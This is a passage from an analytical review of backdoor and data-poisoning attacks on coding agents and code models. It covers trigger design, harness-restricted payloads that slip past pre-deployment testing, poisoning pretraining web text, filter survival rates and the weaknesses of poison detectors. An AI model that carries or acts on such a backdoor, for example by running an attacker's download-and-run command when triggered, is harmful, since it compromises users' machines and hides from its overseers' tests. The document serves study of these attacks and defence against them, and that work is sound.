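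The backdoor also worked in harnesses that were not part of the poisoned training data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in an open-source harness called Pi and 37.3% in Codex CLI. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Codex CLI's rates were probably lower because it wraps shell commands differently from the training data.

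An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. Syros and colleagues made the payload depend on both the keyword and a tool that only Claude Code offers. They added counterfactual examples that contained only one of the two. With both present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of tests on the 4-billion-parameter model and 95.0% on the 9-billion-parameter model. Without the tool, or in Pi, the keyword never triggered the payload in either model. A company that tested the model in Pi before using it in Claude Code could therefore try the exact keyword and still conclude that the model was safe.

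## Poisoned web text that reaches a command-line agent

The attackers behind Kerkoporta and the poisoned trajectories either published a model or got their material into an agent's fine-tuning data. Developers can guard fine-tuning data fairly closely, but they take most of their pretraining text from the open web, where anyone can publish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tests an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining text, with all later training kept clean.

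Earlier work had studied only parts of this route. The 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but used fine-tuning to plant them. Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, but left realistic post-training and agents to future work.

The payload in the new study is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The command is always the same, but the attacker can change the harm it does by replacing the script, even long after the model's release.

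### From web text to an agent

The researchers trained three models from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model read 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web pages. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Three stages of clean training followed:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them about terminal commands and code, plus about 15,000 safe replies to risky requests.
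2. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, which makes the safer answer in each pair more likely.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, with a program checking whether the model's command did the job.

The resulting agent answers each request in a single turn, and its 4-billion-parameter version wrote the exact reference command in only about 12% of ordinary test tasks, whether or not its training data was poisoned. Scores on general benchmarks were also similar, at 58.5% for the poisoned models and 58.3% for the clean one, so testing performance on clean inputs would not have exposed the backdoor.

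The tests count an attack as successful if the model's output contains the download command with the attacker's address. They don't run the command. A second language model checked samples from the most effective type of poison and judged that 94 to 98% of the commands in them would work as written.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The attacker can write the poison in two ways. One is a demonstration, an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with special text, and the attacker doesn't know which markers the victim will use. The researchers therefore used 32 public formats and left out the one they later trained the agent on.

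A document that states the rule needs no conversation. It looks like a commit message, a forum answer or a page from an operations manual, and it mentions as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds of document on 10,000 technical topics, using 20 styles for the demonstrations and 50 for the stated rules. The documents vary so much that the link between trigger and command is one of the few things they have in common.

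The study also compares two triggers. One is a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. In the tests, it appeared in a pasted chat message, log or ticket attached to an unrelated task. The other is any file path that contains the name of a certain AI company. The company's own staff would type such paths while working, so the attacker needs no access to the company once the model is in use. A filter can't just delete the paths, because the agent needs them to do its job.

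The table gives results after all three stages of clean training. The ranges cover three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Poison | Trigger | Model size | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | File path | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Stated rule | File path | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Stated rule | File path | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
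| Stated rule | Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Stated rule | Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Stated rule | Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |
| Demonstration | File path | 4B | 3.2% (1.4–5.9%) | 0.1% |
| Demonstration | Rare string | 4B | 0.0% (0.0–0.1%) | 0.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor succeed more often. With stated rules and the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the lower initial rate to a freshly pretrained model not yet knowing the format in which an agent receives requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points. As with the poisoned trajectories, nothing in the clean data contradicted the backdoor.

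The model had also learned a pattern that generalized beyond the poisoned paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time with paths absent from the poisoned data and 92.2% of the time with paths in it.

### What the comparison of triggers leaves open

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably reflects more than the triggers, because the test requests also differed. The path requests were setup tasks. One published example asks the agent to set up a group of servers with a remote setup script, and downloading and running a script is a normal way to do that. For the rare string, the researchers used tasks such as listing files or checking logs, and rejected any request to download or install something. The harmful command therefore suited the path requests much better. Testing both triggers on both kinds of task would show how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

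The same problem affects the false alarm rate. Poisoned models almost never wrote the payload on prompts without a trigger. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, it appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. But the controls don't include the path requests with another company's name in the path, so they would not reveal whether a model had learned to use the attacker's script for any server setup that mentions a similar path. Such a backdoor would reach more victims but would also be easier to discover.

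### One success in 32 attempts

The headline figures count an attack as successful if the payload appears in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request. The researchers justify this by pointing out that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But the measure makes small probabilities look large. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

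1 − (1 − 0.01)³² = 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%.

The study's appendix gives the single-attempt rates. For the path trigger at 4 billion parameters, the rate was 50.9%, so a user who typed such a request once would have had about an even chance of getting the harmful command. For the rare string, the rate was 1.8%.

The success rate in the study varied by request. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would have produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. On those requests, roughly one attempt in six worked. An attacker who could find out which tasks are susceptible would succeed much more often than the average suggests.

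Whether 32 attempts is reasonable depends on the trigger. Employees of the named company might use several matching paths in a day, but a rare string on an obscure web page might reach an agent once or never.

### A possible reason why stated rules last longer

Stated rules worked better than demonstrations for both triggers, even though a demonstration looks much more like the situation in which the agent will later misbehave. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite. A stated rule would teach it something closer to a belief about which command a situation requires. Clean training shows the agent how to use a terminal but doesn't correct that belief, so the agent can still act on it.

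This is a hypothesis, and the experiments don't rule out simpler explanations. The stated rules came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so the rules showed the model the link in more varied contexts. The demonstrations may also have tied the payload to the 32 conversation formats, none of which the finished agent used. Writing demonstrations in the agent's own format would test this. If they worked as well as stated rules, the format would explain most of the difference. Another test would be to add clean documents that state the correct rule, which should weaken the backdoor if it works like a belief.

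A filter that removes fake conversations from web text would catch the weaker poison and miss the stronger one. However, the model has to learn one particular web address from the stated rules, so that address must recur in many documents. Many genuine installation guides also repeat an address, but a developer could at least check the repeated addresses that appear in download-and-run commands.

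### Smaller doses

The study's abstract says that the attack remains "positive" at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, directly after giving the 92% result. The two figures come from different triggers. The low-dose tests on the 4-billion-parameter model used the rare string, with one training run for each dose:

| Poisoning rate | Documents | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
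|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

A rate of 1.4% means that the payload appeared for 14 of 1,000 requests, or in about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts. These successes are unlikely to be accidents, because a clean model never wrote the attacker's address, and the poisoned model never wrote it on the same tasks without the trigger. But the result is weak evidence of what 2,500 documents would do in another run. Twenty times as many documents produced a lower rate, which the researchers attribute to noise. The run they used for the 0.1% row was also the most successful of three, and the least successful reached only 3.8%.

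The path trigger is more dangerous, but there is less evidence on it at low doses. With 2,500 documents, it never produced the payload in the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models. The researchers tested it in the 4-billion-parameter model only with 250 documents, which had no effect. Their five runs with 250 documents covered all three model sizes and both triggers, and all ended at 0.0%.

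They also report that attack success rises with model size in every configuration. For stated rules at the main dose, average success did rise with each step up in size. The pattern doesn't hold in the single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, where the smallest model reached 0.6%, the middle one 20.8% and the largest 0.8%. The amount of clean text also differed between those runs, so they can't show whether success rises with model size.

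### How the number and the percentage fit together

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish, while here 250 had no effect and 500,000 worked well. The studies use different units as well as different payloads. The poisoning rate depends on three quantities:

rate = n × L / T,

where n is the number of poisoned documents, L is their average length in tokens, and T is the size of the whole corpus in tokens. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In the new study, the 2,500 documents in the lowest dose contained about 500,000. Measured in tokens, the two attacks were of similar size, but one reliably broke the model's output and the other produced a command in one attempt out of about 1,400.

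The difference in payload probably explains much of this. Here the model has to learn an exact command and address, then retain them through three more stages of training. Matsuoka had already cautioned that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour with so few documents.

In Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data as the amount of training text grew, even when some models trained on half or double the usual amount of text for their size. Larger models train on a smaller proportion of poisoned text, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel. The result also held for a second payload, which made a Pythia model switch from English to German.

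The way poisoned documents were spread across training batches mattered as well as their number. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. They suspect that success depends on the number of successive weight updates that include poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues' finding that larger batches weakened backdoors in code models is consistent with this.

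The percentage of poison in the training data and the number of poisoned documents can both describe the same attack, but they lead to very different predictions for larger models. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as in the new study. The attacker needs 50 million documents if success depends on reaching 0.1%, but still only 500,000, or 0.001%, if it depends on the number. The study doesn't show which is right for agents, because its main experiments kept both the corpus and the amount of poison fixed. Pallakonda and colleagues varied them separately when fine-tuning an agent and found that the number mattered, but no one has yet pretrained an agent's model on different amounts of clean text with the same poison.

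### Getting past the web filters

The researchers put their documents into FineWeb after its filters had run. A real attacker would first have to get them onto web pages, then past the software that collects, extracts and filters the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's page would complete this journey. They simulated the posting to avoid polluting real sites. The probability is a product of three terms:

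- 3.4% of web pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, carry comments.
- 71.9% of comments placed on those pages survive when software extracts the plain text.
- 5.5% of the extracted pages then pass the filters for basic quality, English and overall quality used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset must therefore try to poison about 190,000. At the same rate, 2,500 would take about 1.9 million attempts and 500,000 would take about 370 million. Automated posting can manage 190,000 attempts, but 370 million would be a very large spam campaign.

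These figures are for pages tried at random, so an attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts. But the 3.4% includes pages that require an account to post. In a separate count of comment platforms, only about 23% of the pages allowed posting without one. The simulation also doesn't account for comments that spam filters and moderators would remove. All three percentages come from one set of filters, and another developer's filters could let through more or less.

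The result also can't be compared directly with the 250-document threshold, because a page that gets through with one short poisoned comment is not equivalent to one of Souly's poisoned documents. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such short comments would plant a backdoor.

Filters could remove an especially large share of the stated rules, because these imitate technical documents. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran genuine technical documentation through copies of public filtering pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of it, DCLM's kept 0.2%, and the older C4 dataset's kept 55.3%. Many of the 500,000 documents might therefore have failed the filters that produced the dataset they were added to. An attacker could respond by writing in a style that passes more often, such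 as a blog post.

The filters check form rather than meaning. Zhang and colleagues also filtered poisoned data from three published attacks and clean versions of the same data. The shares of poisoned and clean data that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Poisoned files from TrojanPuzzle, the attack on code completion, survived the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, at most 3.3 points less often than the clean files.

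Rewriting web text disrupts poison more. Some developers have a language model paraphrase the text before training to improve its quality. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, random characters survived in 1.2% of poisoned documents and a rare trigger word in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing would remove most gibberish poison and probably most rare-string triggers. A stated rule about a file path might survive more often, but the exact web address would have to survive too. Neither study tested this.

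Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one brand. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest pretrained model's preference for that brand rose by 19 percentage points across the test questions. Clean fine-tuning reduced this increase to 2.6 points, and larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. The agent study found the opposite trend, but the two may not conflict. The brand preference had no trigger, so ordinary conversations could have weakened it directly, whereas a backdoor stays unused during clean training. The models were also smaller than those in the agent study.

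### Poisoning outside research

Poison Fountain is the best-documented attempt to poison code models in the real world. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project launched in January 2026 with the stated aim of damaging AI systems, and that a source told The Register its members work for major US AI companies. Website owners direct AI companies' crawlers to the service, which generates new faulty code and text for every request.

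Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses and examined a sample by hand. Of 164 code files, 109 (66.5%) contained at least one defect, such as reversed logic or a misused library function. Nearly all the code was still syntactically valid, and 93.6% passed StarCoder2's filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Language models were poor substitutes for the human reviewers, so a developer couldn't rely on one to remove the faulty files.

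So far, the service's measurable reach is small. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 of its documents, all from the developer's own server. Ten were code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 filters. But StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, so someone would have to upload the files to one. Another tool already automates such uploads. The clearest case of generated junk reaching a finished training set is a single page of nonsense in FineWeb. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

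Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. Poison Fountain has no trigger, so it is data poisoning in use but not a backdoor.

Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes something closer to a backdoor, though only in a researcher's own tests. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned an open model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. SilentCall needed far more examples (750), presumably because making an unprompted tool call on a certain date is harder to learn than writing one familiar kind of flaw.

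None of these sources reports a confirmed case in which an attacker, rather than a researcher, planted a backdoor in a code model or agent that people were using. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful backdoor causes no symptoms until its trigger appears, and companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have little to examine.

Prompt injections and malicious software packages can cause damage similar to a backdoor's and are easy to mistake for one. The harm from a malicious package comes from the code that the agent or its user installs, whatever model they use. Both attacks can succeed when the model's weights are clean, so reports of them are not evidence that someone poisoned a model.

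After an incident, it may take some work to tell whether a command came from the model's weights or from a web page. If an agent downloads and runs an attacker's script, the machine's logs will show the same command either way. An investigator could repeat the user's request many times, each in a fresh session with the same file paths but no outside text. If the command appears again, the weights are the likely source. This test would fail with the rare-string trigger, because removing the outside text also removes the trigger. The investigator would then have to put the text back piece by piece and check whether any piece that sets off the command contains an instruction to run it.

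## Searching training data for poisoned samples

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poison before training a model on it. An investigation after an incident comes too late to protect whoever ran the command. Guardrail models did poorly at finding poison in agents' trajectories. Researchers have developed other detectors for code, but most look for traces of a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three detectors on poisoned samples that contain no trigger.

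### Ordinary descriptions with insecure code

Each sample in this test pairs a description of a programming task with Python code that carries it out. Improta poisoned a sample by keeping its description and replacing its secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The aim is to make the model write insecure code whenever it gets a similar request. Since no separate cue triggers the insecure code, this attack is data poisoning but not a backdoor in the strict sense.

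The training set had 1,200 samples, and Improta poisoned 60, 120, 180 or 240 of them (5 to 20%). The models tested were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and AST-T5 (226 million), all far smaller than current code assistants. The paper reports how closely the models' code resembled reference solutions but not how often it was insecure, so we can't tell how well the poison worked. This matters for detectors that examine a trained model, because a model that barely learned to write insecure code would contain little trace of the poisoning.

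### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) reasoned that a backdoored image classifier learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's answer, so the trigger should stand out in the representation. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that poisoned samples then resemble each other more than they resemble clean samples of the same class. The detector looks for this shared difference from the clean samples.

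1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record the representation R(xᵢ) of every sample xᵢ.
3. Calculate the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared projection on that direction.
6. If at most m samples could be poisoned, remove the 1.5m samples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

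For image classifiers, steps 2 to 6 run separately on each class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify over 90% of pictures containing the trigger. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of a clean model's.

In a made-up example with two-number representations, four clean samples lie at (1, 0), four more at (−1, 0), and two poisoned samples at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). Subtracting it moves the clean samples to (±1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (0, 4). The second number varies more, so v = (0, 1). Each clean sample then scores 1, and each poisoned one scores 16. A developer who expects at most two poisoned samples removes the three highest-scoring samples, which include both poisoned samples and one clean one.

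The method fails in this example if the poison is too rare or too similar to clean data. With 200 clean samples instead of eight, most of the variation comes from the harmless difference between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the detector uses v = (1, 0) and the two poisoned samples score zero. In the original group of ten, moving the poisoned samples from (0, 5) to (0, 1) would also reduce their scores to zero.

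Tran, Li and Mądry prove that the method can separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The required distance grows as poison gets rarer, from about 11σ at 5% poison to about 35σ at 0.5%. The detector can still succeed at shorter distances, but without this guarantee. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* gives the smaller footprint of rarer poison as a reason for attackers to poison as few samples as possible.

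Hiding the trigger can prevent the detector from finding poisoned samples, even when they are common. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) poisoned 100 of 800 images, and in most tests the detector found none of them, although its threshold allowed it to flag 135 images.

The table compares spectral signatures with the static scanner Semgrep on Improta's untriggered poison. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

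| Poisoned samples | Spectral, CodeBERT | Spectral, CodeT5+ | Spectral, AST-T5 | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 10% / 5% | 28% / 14% | 8% / 7% | 58% / 30% |
| 120 (10%) | 5% / 5% | 21% / 21% | 8% / 8% | 61% / 54% |
| 180 (15%) | 5% / 7% | 25% / 42% | 6% / 9% | 61% / 68% |
| 240 (20%) | 2% / 3% | 25% / 50% | 12% / 25% | 62% / 80% |

If a detector flagged samples at random, the poisoned share of its flags would match the poisoning rate, which is 5% in the first row and 20% in the last. Spectral signatures did about as well as chance or worse on CodeBERT, and hardly better on AST-T5. On CodeT5+ they did two to three times better than chance but still missed most of the poisoned samples. Some of the misses are due to the removal rule. The published scores imply that the detector flagged about 120 samples in most runs, so with 240 poisoned samples even a perfect ranking would have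 caught only half.

Improta attributes the failure to the lack of a trigger. A more specific reason may be that the detector used the output of the model's encoder, which processes the description, and the attacker had left the descriptions unchanged. The insecure code could affect that output only through training. A detector for such samples has to examine both the description and the code. *SafeTune* (2026), a defence for models that write chip designs, assumes that the defender inspects both the prompts and the code.

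Spectral signatures do better when poisoned code contains a trigger, but their success depends heavily on the settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested them on CodeBERT and CodeT5 models that summarise code, using three kinds of trigger. When adapted for code, the method usually scores samples on the ten directions of greatest variation instead of one. With 1% of the data poisoned, the usual settings lowered attack success from 100% to zero for every trigger. With 10% poisoned, attack success stayed at 100% for two of the three.

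The researchers removed 10 or 15% of the data in every test, which may be why this result seems to contradict the rule that rare poison is harder to find. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they deleted at least ten times as many samples as were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the same removal left far more poisoned samples behind.

They also tried 28 combinations of settings. The best combination for each case reduced attack success further in five of nine cases (the paper reports six), once from 100% to 4%, but no single combination was best in every case. Using more directions helped when poison was rare, and using fewer worked slightly better when it was common. A developer doesn't know the poisoning rate and can't measure attack success without the trigger, so has no direct way to find the best settings.

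On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the researchers chose the settings knowing that 1% of the data was poisoned. After removal, the three triggers still worked 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time. All the figures in this test are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the researchers used very few test cases.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A backdoored classifier may label two pictures "speed limit", one because it shows a speed limit sign and the other because it shows a stop sign with the attacker's sticker. The model gives both pictures the same label but relies on different features, and this difference should be visible in its internal activity.

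The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for each sample. After sorting the samples by class, the developer compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres. Because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, the developer then has to decide whether either group is suspicious. There are three ways to check:

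- **Size.** Clean classes tend to split about evenly, while a poisoned group contains roughly the poisoned share of the class.
- **Separation.** A measure called the silhouette score shows how distinct the groups are. In the original tests, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 worked well, with higher scores suggesting poison.
- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect group, then uses it to classify that group. If it mostly disagrees with the group's labels, the labels are probably false.

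In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method separated poisoned samples from clean ones over 99% of the time. Like spectral signatures, it works only if the difference between poisoned and clean samples is the most prominent one in the data. If only a few samples are poisoned, k-means may find a better split among the clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

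Poisoned code without a trigger is even harder to find. Two programs that open a file, one securely and one insecurely, are more similar to each other than to a program that sorts a list, so the samples are likely to be grouped by task rather than by security. The retraining check also becomes more complicated, because a code generator's training data has no fixed set of labels.

Improta tried four versions of the method. On completely clean data, the share of samples they flagged ranged from 1% to 61%, depending on the version and the model. With 20% poison, the best F1 scores were 0.40 on AST-T5 and 0.34 on CodeT5+. F1 combines the detection rate d with the share p of flagged samples that are really poisoned:

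F1 = 2pd / (p + d).

A detector that flagged every sample in this dataset would have a recall (d) of 1 and a precision (p) of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. The best version of activation clustering had an F1 only slightly higher than that.

### Static analysis

Static analysers such as CodeQL look for known flaws without running the code or needing a trained model. Improta ran Semgrep, a free static analyser, on the training samples with a broad set of Python security rules.

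Semgrep can catch poisoned code only if it contains a flaw that one of its rules covers, but the code doesn't need to contain a trigger. Semgrep checks each program separately, so rare poison is no harder to find, and its detection rate stayed between 58% and 62% at all four poisoning rates. When there were 60 poisoned samples, it caught 35 of them and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. It was the best of the three detectors, and Improta recommends it as a first filter.

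The share of flags that were correct rose from 30% to 80% as the poisoning rate increased, mostly because there were more poisoned samples to find. The false positive rate also fell, from 7.6% on the clean dataset (91 of 1,200) to 4.0% with 240 poisoned samples (38 of 960). Semgrep applied the same rules each time, so the poisoned samples had most likely replaced clean ones that it used to flag.

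Semgrep's false alarms may have been concentrated on secure code for risky tasks. Such code contains the same database queries and system commands as insecure code, plus a safeguard that Semgrep's rules may not detect. If they were, deleting everything Semgrep flags could remove some of the examples from which a model learns to handle these tasks safely.

CodeBreaker showed that an attacker can test a payload against public scanners before publishing it. Scanners also cannot detect poison that states a rule in ordinary prose or pairs correct code with a false summary.

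### Looking for unnatural code

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, a detector designed specifically for code. Programmers' code is so repetitive that even a simple statistical model can often predict the next token. An inserted trigger, such as a condition that can never be true, makes the code harder to predict, and KillBadCode searches for the tokens responsible.

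1. Train a model that predicts each token from the three before it, using about 2,000 pieces of code known to be clean.
2. For each piece of code s in the suspect data, calculate H(s), the model's average surprise at its tokens (the cross-entropy).
3. Delete one token t at a time and measure the surprise again. If it falls, record the difference.
4. Add up the differences for each token over the whole dataset: Δ(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without t)).
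5. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and delete every sample that contains one of them.

Step 4 is the main improvement over ONION, which examines each text separately. Clean code contains many unusual names, and within one program they may be harder for the model to predict than the trigger. But the trigger recurs across the poisoned samples, so its total grows with each one.

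Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on five kinds of trigger and four tasks, with 1% of the data poisoned. It found all the poisoned samples in all 20 tests. The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but the individual results average 6.8% and range from 0.5% to 23.4%. In the same tests, spectral signatures found an average of 1 to 26% of the poisoned samples, depending on the task, and activation clustering found 17 to 55%.

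The perfect detection rate doesn't fit one of the retraining results. In the code repair task, the payload was a fixed malicious program that a clean model never wrote. After KillBadCode cleaned the data, a retrained model still wrote this program in 15% of triggered tests. The model could only have learned it from poisoned samples, so the detector probably missed some.

The method's accuracy also depends heavily on implementation details. When the researchers replaced the simple model with CodeLlama, a large language model for code, the false positive rate in one test rose from 4% to 93%. They think large models use so much context that they assign a higher probability to an inserted token. Changing only how the software divides code into tokens reduced the average detection rate on the defect detection task from 100% to 8%.

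KillBadCode can detect a trigger only if it includes an unusual token and occurs often enough to rank in the top ten. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%, so the tests don't show how much rarer the poison could be before ordinary names outranked the trigger. When the researchers chose triggers that suited the surrounding code, the average detection rate was still about 95%. They also tried using a word found in 61% of the Python functions in their dataset as the trigger. The poisoned code looked natural, but the backdoor was weak because the word also appeared in so many unrelated training samples.

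Later attacks have found a better compromise. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rename variables to suit each program and report an average attack success rate of 73.2% after defences. KillBadCode also isn't designed to find triggers in comments, and when the trigger is a formatting style, there is no unusual token for it to delete.

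Improta did not test KillBadCode, which would probably miss most of the untriggered samples because insecure functions consist of tokens programmers use every day. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that most defences, including KillBadCode and activation clustering, do not consistently help against "natural" backdoors. These exist in code models without an attacker having planted them, so there are no planted samples to remove.

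### Why most flagged samples are clean

Suppose a company has 45,000 training samples, of which 225 (0.5%) are poisoned. Its detector flags 90% of the poisoned samples and 5% of the clean ones, a better result than any detector achieved on Improta's data.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 202 | about 2,239 | about 2,441 |
| Not flagged | about 23 | about 42,536 | about 42,559 |

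Only about one flagged sample in twelve is poisoned. There are so many more clean samples that even 5% of them far outnumber the poisoned ones. For a poisoned share ε, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned is

p = dε / (dε + f(1 − ε)) = 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975) ≈ 8.3%.

For half the flagged samples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

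Published figures can hide this problem. The KillBadCode paper reports that 96.4% of the flagged samples in one test were poisoned, with a false positive rate of 3.81%. These figures fit test data with about as many poisoned samples as clean ones. If only 1% of the samples were poisoned, the formula shows that about 21% of the flagged samples would be poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* uses "false positive rate" to mean the clean share of the flagged samples. In the company's case, that share would be 92%, while the false positive rate in the usual sense is 5%.

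As with the agents' trajectories, the number of poisoned samples left after filtering matters more than the share removed. The 23 missed samples could be enough for Wang and colleagues' false summary but would be far too few for SilentCall's backdoor. In the spectral signature experiments, the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the defence's success much better than the detection rate did (rank correlations of 0.76 versus 0.31).

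### Deleting, combining and reviewing

The simplest response is to delete all 2,441 flagged samples. If the company has plenty of data, losing 5% of the clean samples may do little harm. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models trained on the cleaned data scored on average less than half a point lower on ordinary tasks than models trained on the poisoned data. Deletion is riskier when the false alarms are concentrated on one kind of code, as Semgrep's appear to be. The company should check which tasks would lose examples before deleting any.

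A second detector lets the company either catch more poison or keep more clean data. If both detectors have the same rates as before and make their mistakes independently, deleting every sample that either one flags would leave about 2 poisoned samples but remove about 4,366 clean ones. Deleting only the samples that both flag would remove about 112 clean samples but leave 43 poisoned ones. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. A static scanner and KillBadCode are a sensible pair because the scanner looks for insecure code and KillBadCode looks for triggers.

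Human reviewers can check flagged samples before they are deleted. At five minutes each, checking 2,441 samples would take about 200 hours, compared with 3,750 hours for the whole dataset. But reviewers are poor at recognising poisoned samples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports that people identified only 4.45% of the poisoned samples in an experiment from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023).

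Checking whether code is secure is more useful than guessing whether someone meant it to do harm, and it also covers flaws that careless programmers published. Reviewers can repair an insecure sample and keep it as a good example, which avoids losing security-related code. This approach works for Improta's poison, but it won't reveal a trigger attached to harmless code.

### Provenance records

Improta points out that developers often collect code from public sites or download finished datasets without checking them closely. A provenance record makes later checks easier. For each sample, it should give the repository and exact version, the account that contributed it, the date of collection, and any later changes. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, shows whether someone has altered the sample since the hash was computed.

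Such records can make a mediocre detector much more useful. Suppose each repository supplied 20 of the company's 45,000 samples, and the attacker's 225 samples fill about 11 repositories. The detector should flag about 18 of the 20 samples from a poisoned repository but only one, on average, from a clean repository. If false alarms are independent, a clean repository has about a 0.26% chance of having five or more flagged samples. Selecting repositories with at least five flags would therefore pick out nearly all the poisoned ones and about 6 of the 2,239 clean ones. Reviewers would then examine about 17 repositories instead of 2,441 scattered samples.

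The advantage would be smaller in practice. False alarms cluster because one programmer's habits appear throughout a repository. An attacker can also spread the samples over many accounts, but would have to create each account and make it look genuine. Even so, a developer who confirms one poisoned sample can use the records to find everything else from the same contributor and identify the models trained on it. The developer could also limit how many samples any one contributor may supply, although this wouldn't stop attacks that need only a handful.

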